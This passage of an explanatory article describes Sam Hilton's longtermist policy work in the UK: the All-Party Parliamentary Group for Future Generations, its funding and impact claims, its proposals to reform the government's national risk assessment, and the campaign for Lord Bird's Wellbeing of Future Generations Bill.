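# Sam Hilton on longtermist policy in the UK and the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations

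## Sam Hilton and the parliamentary group for future generations

Sam Hilton is a former British civil servant who, from 2019, worked to get the UK Parliament and government to take more account of people not yet born. This work is based on longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Much of it concerns extreme risks, which are risks of national or global catastrophe. These include existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term prospects. Hilton worked mainly through the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations, and most of the evidence on how the group fared comes from reports that Hilton wrote or co-wrote.

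According to the APPG for Future Generations' *About the Secretariat*, Hilton spent five years as a civil service policy adviser. Hilton led the team responsible for the UK's civil nuclear safety policy and, in the Treasury's financial stability team, put together the 2016 amendments to the Banking Reform Act. Both jobs dealt with rare and very damaging failures, and the nuclear work comes up again in Hilton's later proposals on AI. Outside government, Hilton founded and ran Effective Altruism London, a local branch of the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.

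### From student project to paid staff

An APPG is a registered, informal group of MPs and peers from several parties who meet to discuss one subject. APPGs have no formal powers or public funding, so the busier ones rely on charities or companies to pay for a secretariat, the staff outside Parliament who organise events, research and campaigns.

The idea for this APPG came from researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, who argued that better policy for future generations could lower existential risk. FDSD, a British charity concerned with democracy and sustainability, noted in 2018 that an APPG was the first of the researchers' seven recommendations. Cambridge students set up the group in October 2017. CSER reported that it launched in Parliament on 22 January 2018, with Daniel Zeichner MP as chair and 17 other MPs and peers, including the Astronomer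 Royal, Martin Rees.

Students and volunteers ran the group for the first year and a half. By March 2019 it had 23 members, and its events, held about every three months, drew many outside guests but few parliamentarians. The outgoing secretariat had by then chosen Hilton and Caroline Baylon, a researcher in defence and foresight, as its successors. Hilton worked four days a week and Baylon worked one. They started with about £30,000. Natasha Brian joined them full time in spring 2020.

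In *APPG on Future Generations impact report*, Hilton, writing as weeatquince (2020), set out the group's theory of change, in which policy research, a larger group and campaigns together lead to policy changes through parliamentarians. The group works through parliamentarians because its staff cannot vote, table a question or speak in a debate. Research gives members something specific to ask for, a larger membership provides enough people from enough parties to ask for it, and a campaign gets them to ask at the same time. Hilton compared the daily work to a personal assistant's job, except that the staff also set the direction. They wrote the notes, booked the rooms and found the opportunities, while their allies attended the meetings and appeared on television. The position also helped with research, as Hilton thought an hour with the head of a government agency could be as useful as days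 of desk research.

Since an APPG has no powers, part of its job is to get people who do have them to take up a subject. A select committee is an official committee of either House that can call for evidence and publish recommendations, to which the government responds. Hilton cited a 2013 finding by Benton and Russell that the government implements about 40% of these recommendations, and he counted a one-year Lords committee on risk, agreed in 2020, as the group's first real success. A private member's bill, brought by an MP or peer who is not a minister, is a weaker tool because it seldom becomes law. Such bills are often used for campaigning, as one was in the group's campaign for a future generations law.

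### What the money bought

The first 15 months, to May 2020, cost £38,000. Hilton put the figure nearer £80,000 counting the higher salaries the two staff could have earned elsewhere. The next 13 months cost £63,500, which paid for about 1.7 full-time staff, according to *APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021* (Brian and Hilton, 2021).

Membership rose to 75 by April 2020, even though Parliament was preoccupied with Brexit and the group lost some members in a general election. By June 2021 it had reached 108, about 7.5% of all MPs and peers. In *A little bit of funding goes a long way*, Hilton (2021) had hoped for more than 10% that year. Joining commits a parliamentarian to very little, so a better measure is probably event attendance (a median of 13 parliamentarians in 2021) or the number of MPs whom the staff considered highly engaged (seven).

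The staff judged that they had met 59% of their targets for the second period, against a goal of 80%. Four of the missed targets depended on one unfinished inquiry into how policymakers consider the long term. The staff had not published it, so the press could not cover it, the Cabinet Office could not discuss it and the government could not adopt anything from it.

The boldest claim in the 2021 report is that the group produced one major policy win for roughly every £35,000 spent. The two periods together cost £101,500, and Brian and Hilton counted three wins. These were the Lords committee, a government commitment to review its approach to risk assessment, and Scottish Government plans for a future generations commissioner, a public official who would speak for people not yet born. The committee was new and had a year to run, and the other two were promises. Brian and Hilton also cautioned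 that this rate of success might not last, and it did not. The only later "key impact" on Hilton's list is a foresight group in the Ukrainian parliament, which was not Hilton's work.

### Scoring a policy win

Crowds of organisations push on most policy questions, and nearly all of them can claim some credit when something moves. Hilton's answer was to give each change three scores, which *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (2025) defines most fully:

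- **Impact level** (low, medium or high) is how far the change is a meaningful step towards the organisation's own long-term goals. It does not judge whether the goals are good.
- **Attribution** is the organisation's share of all the meaningful outside work that drove the change. Across organisations the shares add up to 100%.
- **Counterfactual impact** is the chance that the change would not have happened without the organisation.

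Attribution and counterfactual impact can differ widely. If a reform needs ten equal steps and ten organisations take one each, each organisation has 10% attribution but 100% counterfactual impact, because the reform would fail without its step. The counterfactual figures then sum to 1,000%. If two organisations both lobby for a change and either alone would have been enough, each has 50% attribution but no counterfactual impact.

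The £35,000 cost per win counts each win whole, which is closer to the counterfactual way of thinking. Counted this way, ten donors who had each paid for one of the ten steps could all report having bought the same reform. In 2021 the secretariat gave itself 95% attribution for the Scottish plans. In 2025 Hilton cut that to 45%, because other organisations had kept up the pressure since, but left the counterfactual score at 95%. The 2025 review also scores the Lords committee and the risk assessment commitment as a single item, which means the same spending bought two wins at about £51,000 each. Hilton now rates one of them as medium impact and the other as low.

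That is still cheap if the scores are right, but they are estimates by the people who did the work, and the outside reviews do little to check them. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Sempere (2021) judged the group very inexpensive, its logic solid and its building of contacts and know-how promising, and wrote that a new hire there "would be at the top of my list" for funding, which Brian and Hilton later quoted. Sempere published the review in June 2021, four months before the attribution figures came out, drew on the group's first report, and warned against using the review for real decisions. Sempere also worried that clumsy early lobbying might put politicians off longtermist ideas, and worried more that the group's existence might discourage someone abler from starting a better one.

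Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations* recommends the group to donors based on its track record, but the record it lists is largely the group's own account. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, used to pass on that recommendation. It stopped because it changed its rule about which evaluators to rely on, so its decision isn't evidence for or against the group.

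### The argument with the Long-Term Future Fund

The group was well reviewed but still had difficulty raising money. By June 2022, according to the EA Forum, it had received over $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and over $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Effective Altruism Funds runs the Long-Term Future Fund, which gave Hilton $62,000 in November 2019. Habryka (2019), explaining the grant on the Fund's behalf, wrote that Hilton seemed to have found "significant traction" in Parliament. But an attempt to raise money for expansion failed around the start of 2021. Hilton took another job that February and cut his work for the group to one day a week.

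In *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* (2022), Hilton made the wider complaint that the Fund invited policy applications but almost never financed attempts to influence policy, especially new ones. Its published reports listed only one such grant, which went to Hilton for a project already under way. Hilton knew of five other applicants who had seemed competent but got nothing, including three groups that wanted to start something like a think tank. Some applicants reported that the Fund had cited risks it could not specify, or an objection from an adviser it would not name. Hilton conceded that this evidence was circumstantial and that the rejected projects might have been bad.

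Hilton guessed that the cause was a difference in how funders and policy people handle risk. Funders look for very senior people they already know, and may let several outside experts veto a project. If the experts object to different things, the project has to meet a much higher bar than any one of them would set. Hilton thought that policy people worry more about choosing the right kind of project, and that funders overlook the risk of missing a moment like Covid by doing nothing.

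Asya Bergal, who then headed the Fund, largely accepted the description and defended the practice. The Fund regularly supported policy research, but Bergal deliberately held projects that deal with policymakers to a much higher bar. The Fund had made about three grants for such projects in the previous year, two of them for new projects. Bergal thought projects of this kind could push harmful policies, turn an issue partisan, make people who care about the long term look incompetent, or deter better groups from working in the same area. Bergal also saw little upside in the rejected projects, because their policy requests did not seem very good.

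Oliver Habryka, probably the Fund manager most sceptical of policy work, went further. He had interviewed Hilton, who described the hour as spent on whether all policy work is a waste of time. Habryka called this a strawman and said he had asked how Hilton would get past the obstacles that seem to make most policy work ineffective. He doubted that longtermists had achieved any real policy successes, and thought that people working inside government often find it hard to think clearly. He asked AI alignment researchers similar questions, though with somewhat more hope of a good answer.

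The two sides largely agreed on what the Fund did. One piece of Hilton's evidence was weaker than it looked, because a commenter from the Fund explained that nearly all policy applicants ask not to have a public write-up. The two sides had still not settled whether the work is worth funding. Hilton replied that there were plenty of policies to ask for, citing a database of more than 250 proposals, and offered the parliamentary group as proof that change comes cheaply. A year earlier, Sempere had been friendlier but closer to Bergal's view, finding that modest proposals were available but no ambitious longtermist agenda that the group could simply push. Neither a long list of proposals nor a track record scored by the applicant settles the question.

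### A group that depended on one person

Brian resigned in March 2022. Baylon took over most of the work, going full time in about November that year. The group had worked on long-term decision-making, national risk management and pandemics under Hilton, but under Baylon it moved towards defence, Ukraine and scenario planning. One of its main publications in this period was a set of scenarios for Ukraine in 2040. Hilton later thought that donors from effective altruism might for a while have been paying for work that did not closely match their interests, and he regretted not warning them more clearly.

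In early 2024 a family emergency took Baylon to the United States. The group had no steady income to pay for cover, and in March 2024, with no secretariat, it lost its registration. Hilton concluded that small organisations are vulnerable to illness and sudden departures, and saw little that anyone could have done differently. Hilton was less sure about the earlier decision to step back, thinking that moving on had probably done more good in the end but that, given what Hilton knew in 2021, it might have been right to keep going, even unpaid.

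Baylon resumed the work in mid-2025. Hilton says the group was back on the register and holding events in November 2025, with new officers and without Hilton, who has left the project completely. Parallel Parliament's *Communities of Inquiry across the Generations APPG*, which covers a different and apparently defunct group, uses the register of 12 January 2026 and directs readers to a "Future Generations APPG". This is consistent with Hilton's account, but the page is not a register entry.

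The group's chair, Bambos Charalambous MP, announced the inquiry in March 2020 in the PoliticsHome article *We must look to the long-term*. The staff took evidence from former heads of the civil service, former ministers and the Nobel laureate Angus Deaton, and planned to publish in early 2021. In December 2025 the inquiry was still unpublished. Hilton said then that the draft was nearly finished and had very good material in it, but was out of date and needed rewriting. Baylon planned to return to it within a few months, but no published version seems to have appeared since.

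## Reforming how the UK government assesses extreme risks

Two of the secretariat's three claimed wins, the Lords committee and the promise to review risk assessment, concern the national risk assessment, the government's internal ranking of threats to the UK by likelihood and impact. Its official name is the National Security Risk Assessment, and the National Risk Register is its public version. Departments use the assessment to decide which emergencies to plan for, so if officials leave out or underrate a threat, there may be no plan for it if it occurs.

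### How the assessment worked

The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), described how the government assessed risks around 2020. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a team in the Cabinet Office, ran the assessment every two years, but departments did most of the work. Each department looked for threats in its own field and wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each one, set somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. Expert groups challenged the scenario, and the department scored it from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. Each extra point for likelihood meant the event was ten times as likely to happen within two years. The impact score covered deaths, economic damage, disruption to essential services and several other kinds of harm. Scientific advisers and ministers signed off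 the final assessment, which in 2019 contained about 130 risks.

Each risk then belonged to a single department, whose secretary of state had to prepare for it. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat could press departments to take part, but it had no power to audit their plans.

### What Hilton and Baylon found wrong

According to the APPG for Future Generations, Hilton and Baylon interviewed twelve current and former civil servants, mostly in 2019. Their findings appeared in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Risk management in the UK* in November 2020, and the APPG launched the paper at an online event in February 2021. Hilton gave the Lords committee more detail that month in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*. Hilton and Baylon thought the British system was better than most countries' but worried that it tended to miss threats that were new, rare or hard to quantify.

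One reason was the time horizon, which officials had shortened from five years to two in 2019. A new technology that was very unlikely to cause a disaster within two years, but quite likely to cause one within ten, could therefore drop out. Hilton's example was disinformation, which officials added to the register only in 2020, after it had led to attacks on 5G equipment. (The group's proposed future generations law asked for a risk report looking 25 years ahead.)

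Officials also left out anything less likely than once in 100,000 years. Hilton pointed out that a supervolcanic eruption big enough to stop world food production is about that unlikely, yet the country could prepare for one cheaply by stockpiling mushroom spores and bacteria that feed on wood. A cut-off also needs a decent estimate of likelihood. For a threat that has never happened, there may be little to go on except a guess, and a guess that is slightly too low removes the threat from the list. When officials could use past events, they relied heavily on recent ones. They added volcanic ash in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011, although evidence from the 1700s already showed the danger.

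The government's worst-case scenarios also made comparisons between risks misleading. In 2011 the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson told MPs that the real worst case for bird flu, in which it spreads between people and kills 60% of those infected, had seemed "almost unpreparable for". Planners had used the 1918 Spanish flu instead, because the NHS could reasonably plan for it. That may be sensible for planning, but the government then used the same scenarios to compare risks, as though they measured how bad each danger was. Hilton calculated that the 2020 register's worst case for a financial crisis was 10,000 times less damaging than other government estimates of such a crisis.

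The impact scale made this worse because it stopped at 5, which covered anything above 1,000 deaths or £10 billion. A disaster that killed 2,000 people could score the same as one that killed 200,000. Hilton reckoned that if the scale had continued upwards, Covid would have scored 7 or 8 and the 2008 financial crisis about 7.

Once departments were assigned their risks, nobody checked whether their plans were good, and there was no central pool of experts to help write them. The health department's flu strategy had no discussion of lockdowns. Other parts of government did much better, and Hilton praised the plan for flooding in the Thames Estuary, which allows for different rates of sea level rise.

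### The estimate of 100 deaths

The standard example of the system failing is the 2017 register, in which officials estimated that an emerging infectious disease might make several thousand people ill and cause "up to 100 fatalities". By November 2021 the UK had recorded 166,730 deaths from Covid. Lord Arbuthnot, who chaired the Lords committee, recalled in a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 2023) that a senior official had told the committee other governments saw the British assessment as a gold standard.

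In July 2020, Hilton, the philosopher Toby Ord and Haydn Belfield tried to explain the figure in evidence that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity Institute, Ord's research centre in Oxford, gave to MPs. They thought officials had extrapolated from SARS in 2002 and Ebola in 2013, paid too little attention to the trends that make pandemics more likely, and treated influenza as the only disease that could infect much of the population. They suggested three categories instead: an uncontainable disease that kills few of those infected, a containable disease that kills many, and a disease that is both uncontainable and very deadly. They had seen no sign that anyone was preparing for the last.

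Hilton and Baylon concluded that the estimate was "an inevitable feature of a flawed system". The example only partly supports this. The two-year horizon can't explain a figure from 2017, when the register still looked five years ahead. Nor can the cut-off for unlikely events, because officials had rated emerging diseases four out of five for likelihood. They misjudged the impact, and the complaints about recent events and badly drawn categories explain that error much better than the others do. Officials had allowed for up to 750,000 deaths from pandemic flu, so they knew a pandemic could be enormous but expected it to be flu. The civil servants whom Hilton and Baylon interviewed thought the 2017 figures were justifiable on the evidence of the time. Hilton disagreed, citing a 2016 World Economic Forum report that a SARS-like disease could kill tens of millions.

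### The remedies

Hilton and Baylon wanted the government to learn from Covid without preparing only for another pandemic. Their main proposals for the assessment itself were:

- Include unlikely and emerging risks, and look for them with tabletop exercises and red teams (people whose job is to find the holes in a plan).
- Write two worst cases for each risk, one assuming no precautions and one assuming the precautions already in place. Officials can compare risks using the first, while the second shows how much damage the government is still prepared to accept.
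- Rate how vulnerable the country is to each threat, which is often easier to judge than how likely the threat is and does not depend on a time horizon.
- Ask an independent body to review the whole assessment, as the Swiss government does with the Paul Scherrer Institute.

They also wanted a government chief risk officer, with a unit that had some independence from ministers. Large companies often have such an officer as part of a "three lines of defence" model, which separates the people who manage a risk from those who oversee them and those who audit the whole arrangement. Ord, in *Three lines of defence*, proposed a version for government to the Lords committee and attached extracts from Hilton and Baylon's paper. A fuller version followed from Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021), in *Future Proof*, a report for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. Hilton is the only named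 contributor to its section on risk management. The three lines would work like this:

- First line: units of two to six civil servants inside departments look after particular extreme risks from day to day. One might work on protecting the electricity grid from solar storms, for example. Ministers remain accountable for their departments' risks.
- Second line: the chief risk officer, at the head of an Office of Risk Management, assigns each risk to a minister, checks whether the department's plan is good enough and provides experts to help improve it.
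- Third line: a National Extreme Risks Institute, independent of government and accountable to Parliament, makes its own assessments and audits the government's. Its staff have security clearance, so that they can see the confidential material.

Ord and colleagues estimate the cost at £8.3 million a year. In Ord's breakdown, about half of that pays for the three lines, and the rest is a fund for the first round of changes.

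Ord and colleagues admitted that the new bodies might become a silo. They thought this worth risking because the main problem was accountability, and they believed urgent business would keep pushing risk aside unless one person was responsible for it. A cheaper option was to give the third line to the National Audit Office, which already audits government spending but would lack the specialist knowledge. The government later raised nearly the opposite worry, that a new post might make departments feel less responsible for their own risks.

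### From the parliamentary group to a Lords committee

Lord Rees and 16 other members of the parliamentary group asked the House of Lords to set up a committee on risk. Hilton worked for Rees on the case for the committee while writing the paper with Baylon. The Lords Liaison Committee, which recommends subjects for special inquiries, backed the idea in 2020 as the pandemic spread, and the Lords appointed the new committee that October with Rees as a member. It received 99 written submissions, heard 85 witnesses and held two private conversations with ministers about changes to the assessment before publishing its report in December 2021.

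This is the better documented of the two routes, because both the request and the result are public. According to Hansard, a minister told the Lords in January 2023 that Rees had "fathered" the report. The secretariat's contribution is harder to establish, because Rees had helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and might well have asked for a committee without any help, and the pandemic made the subject hard to refuse.

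The committee's conclusions were close to Hilton and Baylon's. It found a bias against unlikely but very damaging risks, judged the assessment "not rigorous enough to justify the confidence placed in it", and called for an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a chief risk officer. The committee received Hilton's analysis both directly and through Ord, but it had so many witnesses that these ideas may have come from others.

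### From the paper to a government promise

The paper's effect on ministers is harder to trace. In November 2020, the month it came out, Cabinet Office staff said in an email that they would review the assessment's methodology and that the team would be in touch. Someone also appears to have sent the paper to John Bew, who was leading the Integrated Review, the government's review of security, defence and foreign policy. The launch in February 2021 drew 32 people, including nine MPs, 14 peers and two senior civil servants who worked on risk. In March the government published the Integrated Review, in which it promised "to review our approach to risk assessment". The Deputy National Security Adviser also thanked Hilton in a letter and credited Hilton's work with contributing to the Integrated Review.

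All of this comes from Brian and Hilton. It is good evidence that officials knew and valued the work, but weaker evidence that the work changed what they did. The email came three months before the launch, so the launch can't have prompted the decision to hold a review, although it may have helped turn a private plan into a public promise. The letter, as Brian and Hilton describe it, concerns the whole Integrated Review, not this one line. Covid had also given the government an obvious reason to re-examine its risk assessment.

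Before writing the paper, Brian and Hilton would have put the chance of the government making the change anyway at under 10%. But success came so easily that they wondered whether officials had already planned to do what they recommended. They raised the chance to about a third, which gave a counterfactual score of 67%.

That still looks generous. In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), officials wrote that they had "identified separately" many of the Lords committee's improvements, through internal exercises and other reports on Covid. Governments like to claim they had ideas first, so this isn't conclusive, but it makes the one-in-three chance seem low. The attribution score of 85% doesn't help here, since it counts only the work of outsiders and could be right even if officials had been planning the review all along.

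### What changed by December 2025

In the December 2025 review, Hilton looked at what had come of the committee and the promise. The biggest improvement was in identifying risks. Hilton found that the public register was more detailed, relied less on reasonable worst cases, and assessed some risks five years ahead. This last change partly restored what officials had dropped in 2019. The register still left out some very unlikely disasters, such as supervolcanoes, and had no entry for AI risk. Hilton could judge only from the public version, so the classified assessment may be better.

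Accountability had hardly improved. The Cabinet Office now had a resilience director and a head of resilience, but the role had no statutory powers and did not oversee risk management across government. Resilience had improved slightly, with a new government framework and stronger Local Resilience Forums, the partnerships of emergency services and councils that plan for disasters locally. Hilton found no public change to the spending rules that discourage long-term investment in preparedness.

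The government's answers in 2022 fit this pattern fairly well. The Cabinet Office described a review of the assessment that was already under way, with several hundred contributors and a separate study by the Royal Academy of Engineering. Hilton later saw the most progress in this area. The government promised only "further consideration" of a chief risk officer, once the Covid inquiry and another review had reported. It agreed with the principle of investing in resilience and offered more work on a spending target. By January 2023, according to Hansard, it had set up a resilience directorate and a crisis unit inside the Cabinet Office, which fell short of the independent office the committee wanted.

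Hilton lowered the impact score from high to "Medium (?)", adding the question mark because so much happens in private. He reduced attribution from 85% to 50%, since the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and others had worked to get the recommendations adopted, and kept the counterfactual score at 67%. The comparison is rough because the earlier figures covered only the promise, while the new ones also cover the Lords committee.

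Hilton concluded that "a government commitment does not a policy change make" and that somebody has to keep pressing until the change happens. For example, according to Hilton, the government committed in 2023 to a process for outside experts to challenge its risk assessment, but by the end of 2025 there was no visible sign that it had done so. In July 2025 a new government promised more outside scrutiny and red-teaming of its risk planning, and Hilton was waiting to see whether that would happen.

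Hilton had expected to find that the gains had disappeared after the secretariat moved on to other work, but other organisations had done much of the follow-up. For example, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* asked again for a single person accountable for risk, and noted that officials were already exploring the three lines model. Hilton concluded that in a crowded field a small group can sometimes fail to follow up without losing everything, because its allies may continue the work.

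## The campaign for a future generations law

The parliamentary group also campaigned for a law that would make every public body plan for people not yet born. Brian and Hilton roughly estimate that this campaign took a quarter of the staff's time between June 2020 and June 2021, twice as much as the risk management paper. Hilton's *A practical guide to long-term planning* (2021) gives the clearest account of the thinking behind the campaign.

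### Planning thirty years ahead

Hilton looked at institutions that seemed to plan well, mostly British ones, and found that nearly all their long-term plans had the same structure. They begin with a vision, often undated, which needs enough cross-party support to survive a change of government. They then move to a broad target 10 to 30 years away, more detailed targets a few years ahead, and finally plans for the immediate work. In the better cases, somebody also checks progress and holds the planners to account.

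The Climate Change Act 2008 is Hilton's clearest example. Since an amendment in 2019, it has committed the UK to net zero emissions by 2050. The Climate Change Committee recommends emissions targets 5 to 15 years ahead, called "carbon budgets", and the government works out which policies will meet them.

Even in forestry, targets seem to reach only about 30 years ahead. Some critics told Hilton that longtermists think thousands or billions of years ahead and so need different tools. Hilton replied that nobody can make a billion-year plan that differs in practice from a thousand-year one. The best that planners can usually do is leave people 30 years from now in a good position to handle whatever comes next.

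One commenter on the guide thought Hilton had conflated two uses of concern for the future. Longtermists mostly use it to choose which problems to work on, such as existential risk, whereas Hilton was describing how to plan better in any field. The distinction matters for the proposed law, which covered every field, including many that may make little difference to the far future.

### How officials count future harm

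Even a government with a good plan has to decide how much to spend now to prevent harm later. Officials usually discount the later harm, which means counting it as smaller than the same harm today. Hilton gave the Treasury's rate in 2021 as 3.5% a year, which combines three things:

- 0.5% for pure time preference, or caring less about something simply because it happens later
- 2% for economic growth, because an extra pound is worth less to richer people
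- 1% for the risk that a catastrophe wipes out the benefit

Nearly all longtermists would reject the first part, Hilton wrote. For extinction risks the growth part drops out as well, presumably because it assumes that there will be richer people in the future, and extinction would mean there were none. The catastrophe part stays. The choice of rate changes the value today of £100 million of future harm a great deal:

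| Rate | What it includes | Harm in 30 years | Harm in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | All three parts | £36m | £3m |
| 3% | Growth and catastrophe | £41m | £5m |
| 1% | Catastrophe only | £74m | £37m |

Dropping time preference alone therefore changes little, and most of the difference comes from the growth part. A lower discount rate also makes no difference to harm that officials don't count. Hilton noted that the government's calculator for assessing regulations ignored everything after ten years, and that the Treasury estimated a policy's effects for only five years.

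### Lord Bird's bill

Wales already had a law meant to correct this kind of short-termism. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 set national goals based on a public consultation called "The Wales We Want", and Wales has a future generations commissioner. Lord Bird, the founder of *The Big Issue* and co-chair of the parliamentary group, wanted something similar for the whole UK. According to FDSD, he introduced his first bill in January 2020. In March 2020, the government said it could not support the bill "as it stands", and Bird introduced a redrafted version in May 2021.

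In the explanatory notes, Bird (2021) argued that today's laws bind people who had no say in them. He also answered the objection that nobody knows what future people will want. He cited the political theorist Dennis Thompson and wrote that some of their needs are easy to predict, since they won't want toxic chemicals or foul air.

The text of UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* runs to dozens of sections, but the main process would have gone like this:

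1. The government holds a "national conversation", a public consultation on wellbeing goals for the UK. A minister then sets the goals and reviews them every five years.
2. Each public body publishes objectives designed to maximise its contribution to every goal, and has a duty to meet them.
3. A public body that wants to change spending, tax or policy publishes an assessment of the effects over at least 25 years, or explains why it doesn't need one.
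4. Within a year of each general election, ministers publish a report on risks over at least the next 25 years, including unlikely but very damaging ones, with each department's plans for dealing with them.
5. A Future Generations Commission reviews public bodies and makes recommendations. They must take reasonable steps to follow these unless they have a good reason not to or choose another course. If a body fails in its duties, the Commission can take it to court, and so can anyone else.

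The proposed law would also create a parliamentary committee and a citizens' panel of at least 50 people, require a responsible minister in every department, and give extra work to the National Audit Office and the Office for Budget Responsibility.

Bird's staff wrote most of this, using the Welsh Act as a template. Hilton was the main person from effective altruism working on the campaign but never ran it. The secretariat helped redesign the bill to appeal to Conservatives, and introduced the campaign manager to Simon Fell, the Conservative MP who later took up the bill in the Commons. Hilton's biggest contribution to the text was the section on risks in step 4. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had noted in 2018 that nobody seemed to be considering global catastrophic risks under the Welsh Act, so this was a real addition. On advice from the Centre's staff, Hilton used the phrase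 "global risks" instead of "existential risks".

### Hilton's argument and its weak point

Hilton wrote out the full argument for the bill only in March 2022, in reply to critics. It has four premises:

1. The UK government does not plan for the long term. Some departments look about ten years ahead, but no single document sets out a long-term strategy for the country.
2. Good long-term planning involves setting long-term goals, setting nearer objectives that lead to them, working towards both and tracking progress.
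3. Politically neutral oversight helps a great deal. Senior policy experts had pointed Hilton to cases where planning seemed to have gone well, including the Climate Change Committee and the Bank of England, and all of them had it.
4. A law can require the government to do these things.

Hilton concluded that such a law would make the government better at planning for the long term.

That follows only if a government that has to plan will plan well. Hilton did not claim to have shown this. He called the approach a best guess and the evidence from Wales mixed, with some signs that the Act was encouraging officials to think further ahead. The third premise is also weak because it rests on a list of successes. If plans that failed had neutral oversight too, the pattern would be very weak evidence that such oversight helps.

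### What the critics said

Larks, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, and John Myers, a campaigner for planning reform, criticised the bill in *Concerns with the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* (2022). They supported its aims but thought that passing it as drafted could significantly damage people's welfare now and in the future. Hilton had seen a draft of their critique and replied the same day.

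Much of Larks and Myers's concern was that the bill's duties were vague. It required public bodies to meet present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". Read literally, this might rule out a project that brought huge benefits now at a tiny cost later. Hilton agreed that the definition was hard to work with, but it had been widely used since the UN introduced it in 1987, and vague wording lets ministers adapt a law as they learn. The bill is also less absolute than Larks and Myers feared. A public body only has to act in a way that "seeks to ensure" the principle, and section 7 requires it to consider the balance between short-term and long-term needs. Asking a body to maximise its contribution to every goal at once is harder to defend, because goals conflict. Hilton also admitted that a law meant as an experiment should include a date for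 a formal review, which the bill lacked.

Vague duties are more dangerous if people can sue over them. Larks and Myers thought judges were badly equipped to weigh long-term costs and benefits, and would tend instead to check whether officials had filled in the right forms. Hilton agreed and would have removed the courts' role. The Welsh courts had refused to intervene under the 2015 Act, but Bird's bill gave judges stronger powers, including fining public bodies.

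Larks and Myers also expected people to use the new duties to block roads, railways and power lines that future generations would need. They wrote that the Welsh Act had led Wales to cancel a road whose expected benefits were 2.2 times its costs, and then to halt all road investment. Hilton did not dispute the example but argued that Wales had chosen goals that put the environment ahead of infrastructure, and that a planning law should help a government reach whatever goals it has chosen. Both sides may have made too much of this case, because the order of events doesn't show that the Act caused the cancellation. The courts had not intervened, so any effect must have come through ministers' own judgement.

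Hilton conceded more on the general danger, accepting that the draft had too many oversight bodies and could make it too easy to block things. Two days later Hilton added that any attempt to give future generations a voice would create some red tape, which might harm the people Myers was trying to help, who are often a country's poorest. Hilton still thought the attempt worthwhile, and gave the draft three and a half stars out of five for keeping red tape down. Myers didn't accept that red tape was unavoidable. He thought the three lines of defence for extreme risks, which both sides favoured, might give future people a voice without adding any.

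A related worry was that impact assessments would slow government purchasing in an emergency, as existing rules had when officials tried to buy protective equipment during Covid. Hilton thought this risk was very small, because a public body could skip the assessment and say why.

Larks and Myers also expected capture, with better-off people dominating the national conversation and the Commission drifting towards their concerns and away from catastrophic risks. Hilton thought this missed the point, because the bill was only a framework and did not say what the goals should be. That is a fair defence of the bill as a planning law but a poor one for a longtermist, because if the public chose goals unrelated to extreme risks, little besides Hilton's section on risks would keep the government's attention on those risks.

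### Whether governments should plan more

Myers disagreed most deeply with Hilton's first premise. He said the government does make long-term plans, often very badly. Since the 1930s, for example, it had tried to move jobs away from the most productive parts of the country, at what he considered enormous cost. He thought a general duty to plan could produce more bad plans, and that the successful institutions on Hilton's list each dealt with a single sector.

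Hilton objected that this was a one-sided list of anecdotes, and gave examples of long-term planning that had gone well, including financial stability, flood defence, nuclear decommissioning and sewers. Hilton also wanted very strong evidence before accepting an argument for leaving a problem alone, and asked whether Myers would want to stop the government from making long-term plans if it already did so regularly.

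Neither list is strong evidence, because each side picked its own examples. Myers more usefully suggested trying the duty out first, either in a few sectors or on a random selection of mayors, and comparing the results with places without it. He thought plans for particular sectors might be even more productive. Hilton agreed about sectors and said the secretariat had been moving towards such plans since August 2021, but he did not want to give up on general reforms.

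Another commenter pointed out that vagueness and capture could also affect the three lines of defence, which Larks and Myers had recommended. Myers accepted that any institution can drift, but thought that extreme risks are easier to define precisely, which makes it easier to check whether a body set up to deal with them is doing its job.

### A bill that was not meant to pass

Hilton also argued that the critics were judging the draft as a future law when it was really a campaign tool. Bird's team had no professional legal drafters, and had chosen to include everyone's ideas because politicians like to support a bill that contains their own. Hilton thought this made the bill worse but more popular, and would have preferred something shorter. Still, Hilton thought the draft would do more good than harm even if it became law, and was not supporting a harmful bill for the sake of publicity.

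Myers agreed that the bill had almost no chance of passing, but thought a later bill might copy it. He also wanted to know which parts people were supporting. If the popular parts were the bad ones, the campaign was building support for bad ideas, and he thought, less confidently, that no bill might have been better.

Hilton's evidence of success doesn't settle this question. Hilton cited support from more than 70 MPs and 40 peers, which shows that they liked something in a long list, but not that they liked its core. Hilton also cited 266 media pieces, but Brian and Hilton had earlier given that figure for coverage of a report the campaign published. By 2025 Hilton was complaining that policy groups count newspaper mentions as impact when they clearly are not.

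Hilton was right about the bill's chances. It did better than most private members' bills, completing its passage through the Lords on 4 February 2022, according to Big Issue's *Lord Bird's Private Members Bill*, and reaching the Commons four days later, but it never became law. Bird reintroduced it in the next parliamentary session, in July 2022, and that version also failed.

### The Scottish promise

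Scotland seemed much more promising. Philippa Whitford, a Scottish National Party (SNP) MP and a vice-chair of the parliamentary group, became interested in the bill after one of the group's events and wanted a Scottish version. The secretariat introduced Whitford to the Welsh commissioner, Sophie Howe, and helped draft a resolution, which the SNP conference passed by a large majority in November 2020. The staff then brought in charities to help get it into the party's manifesto.

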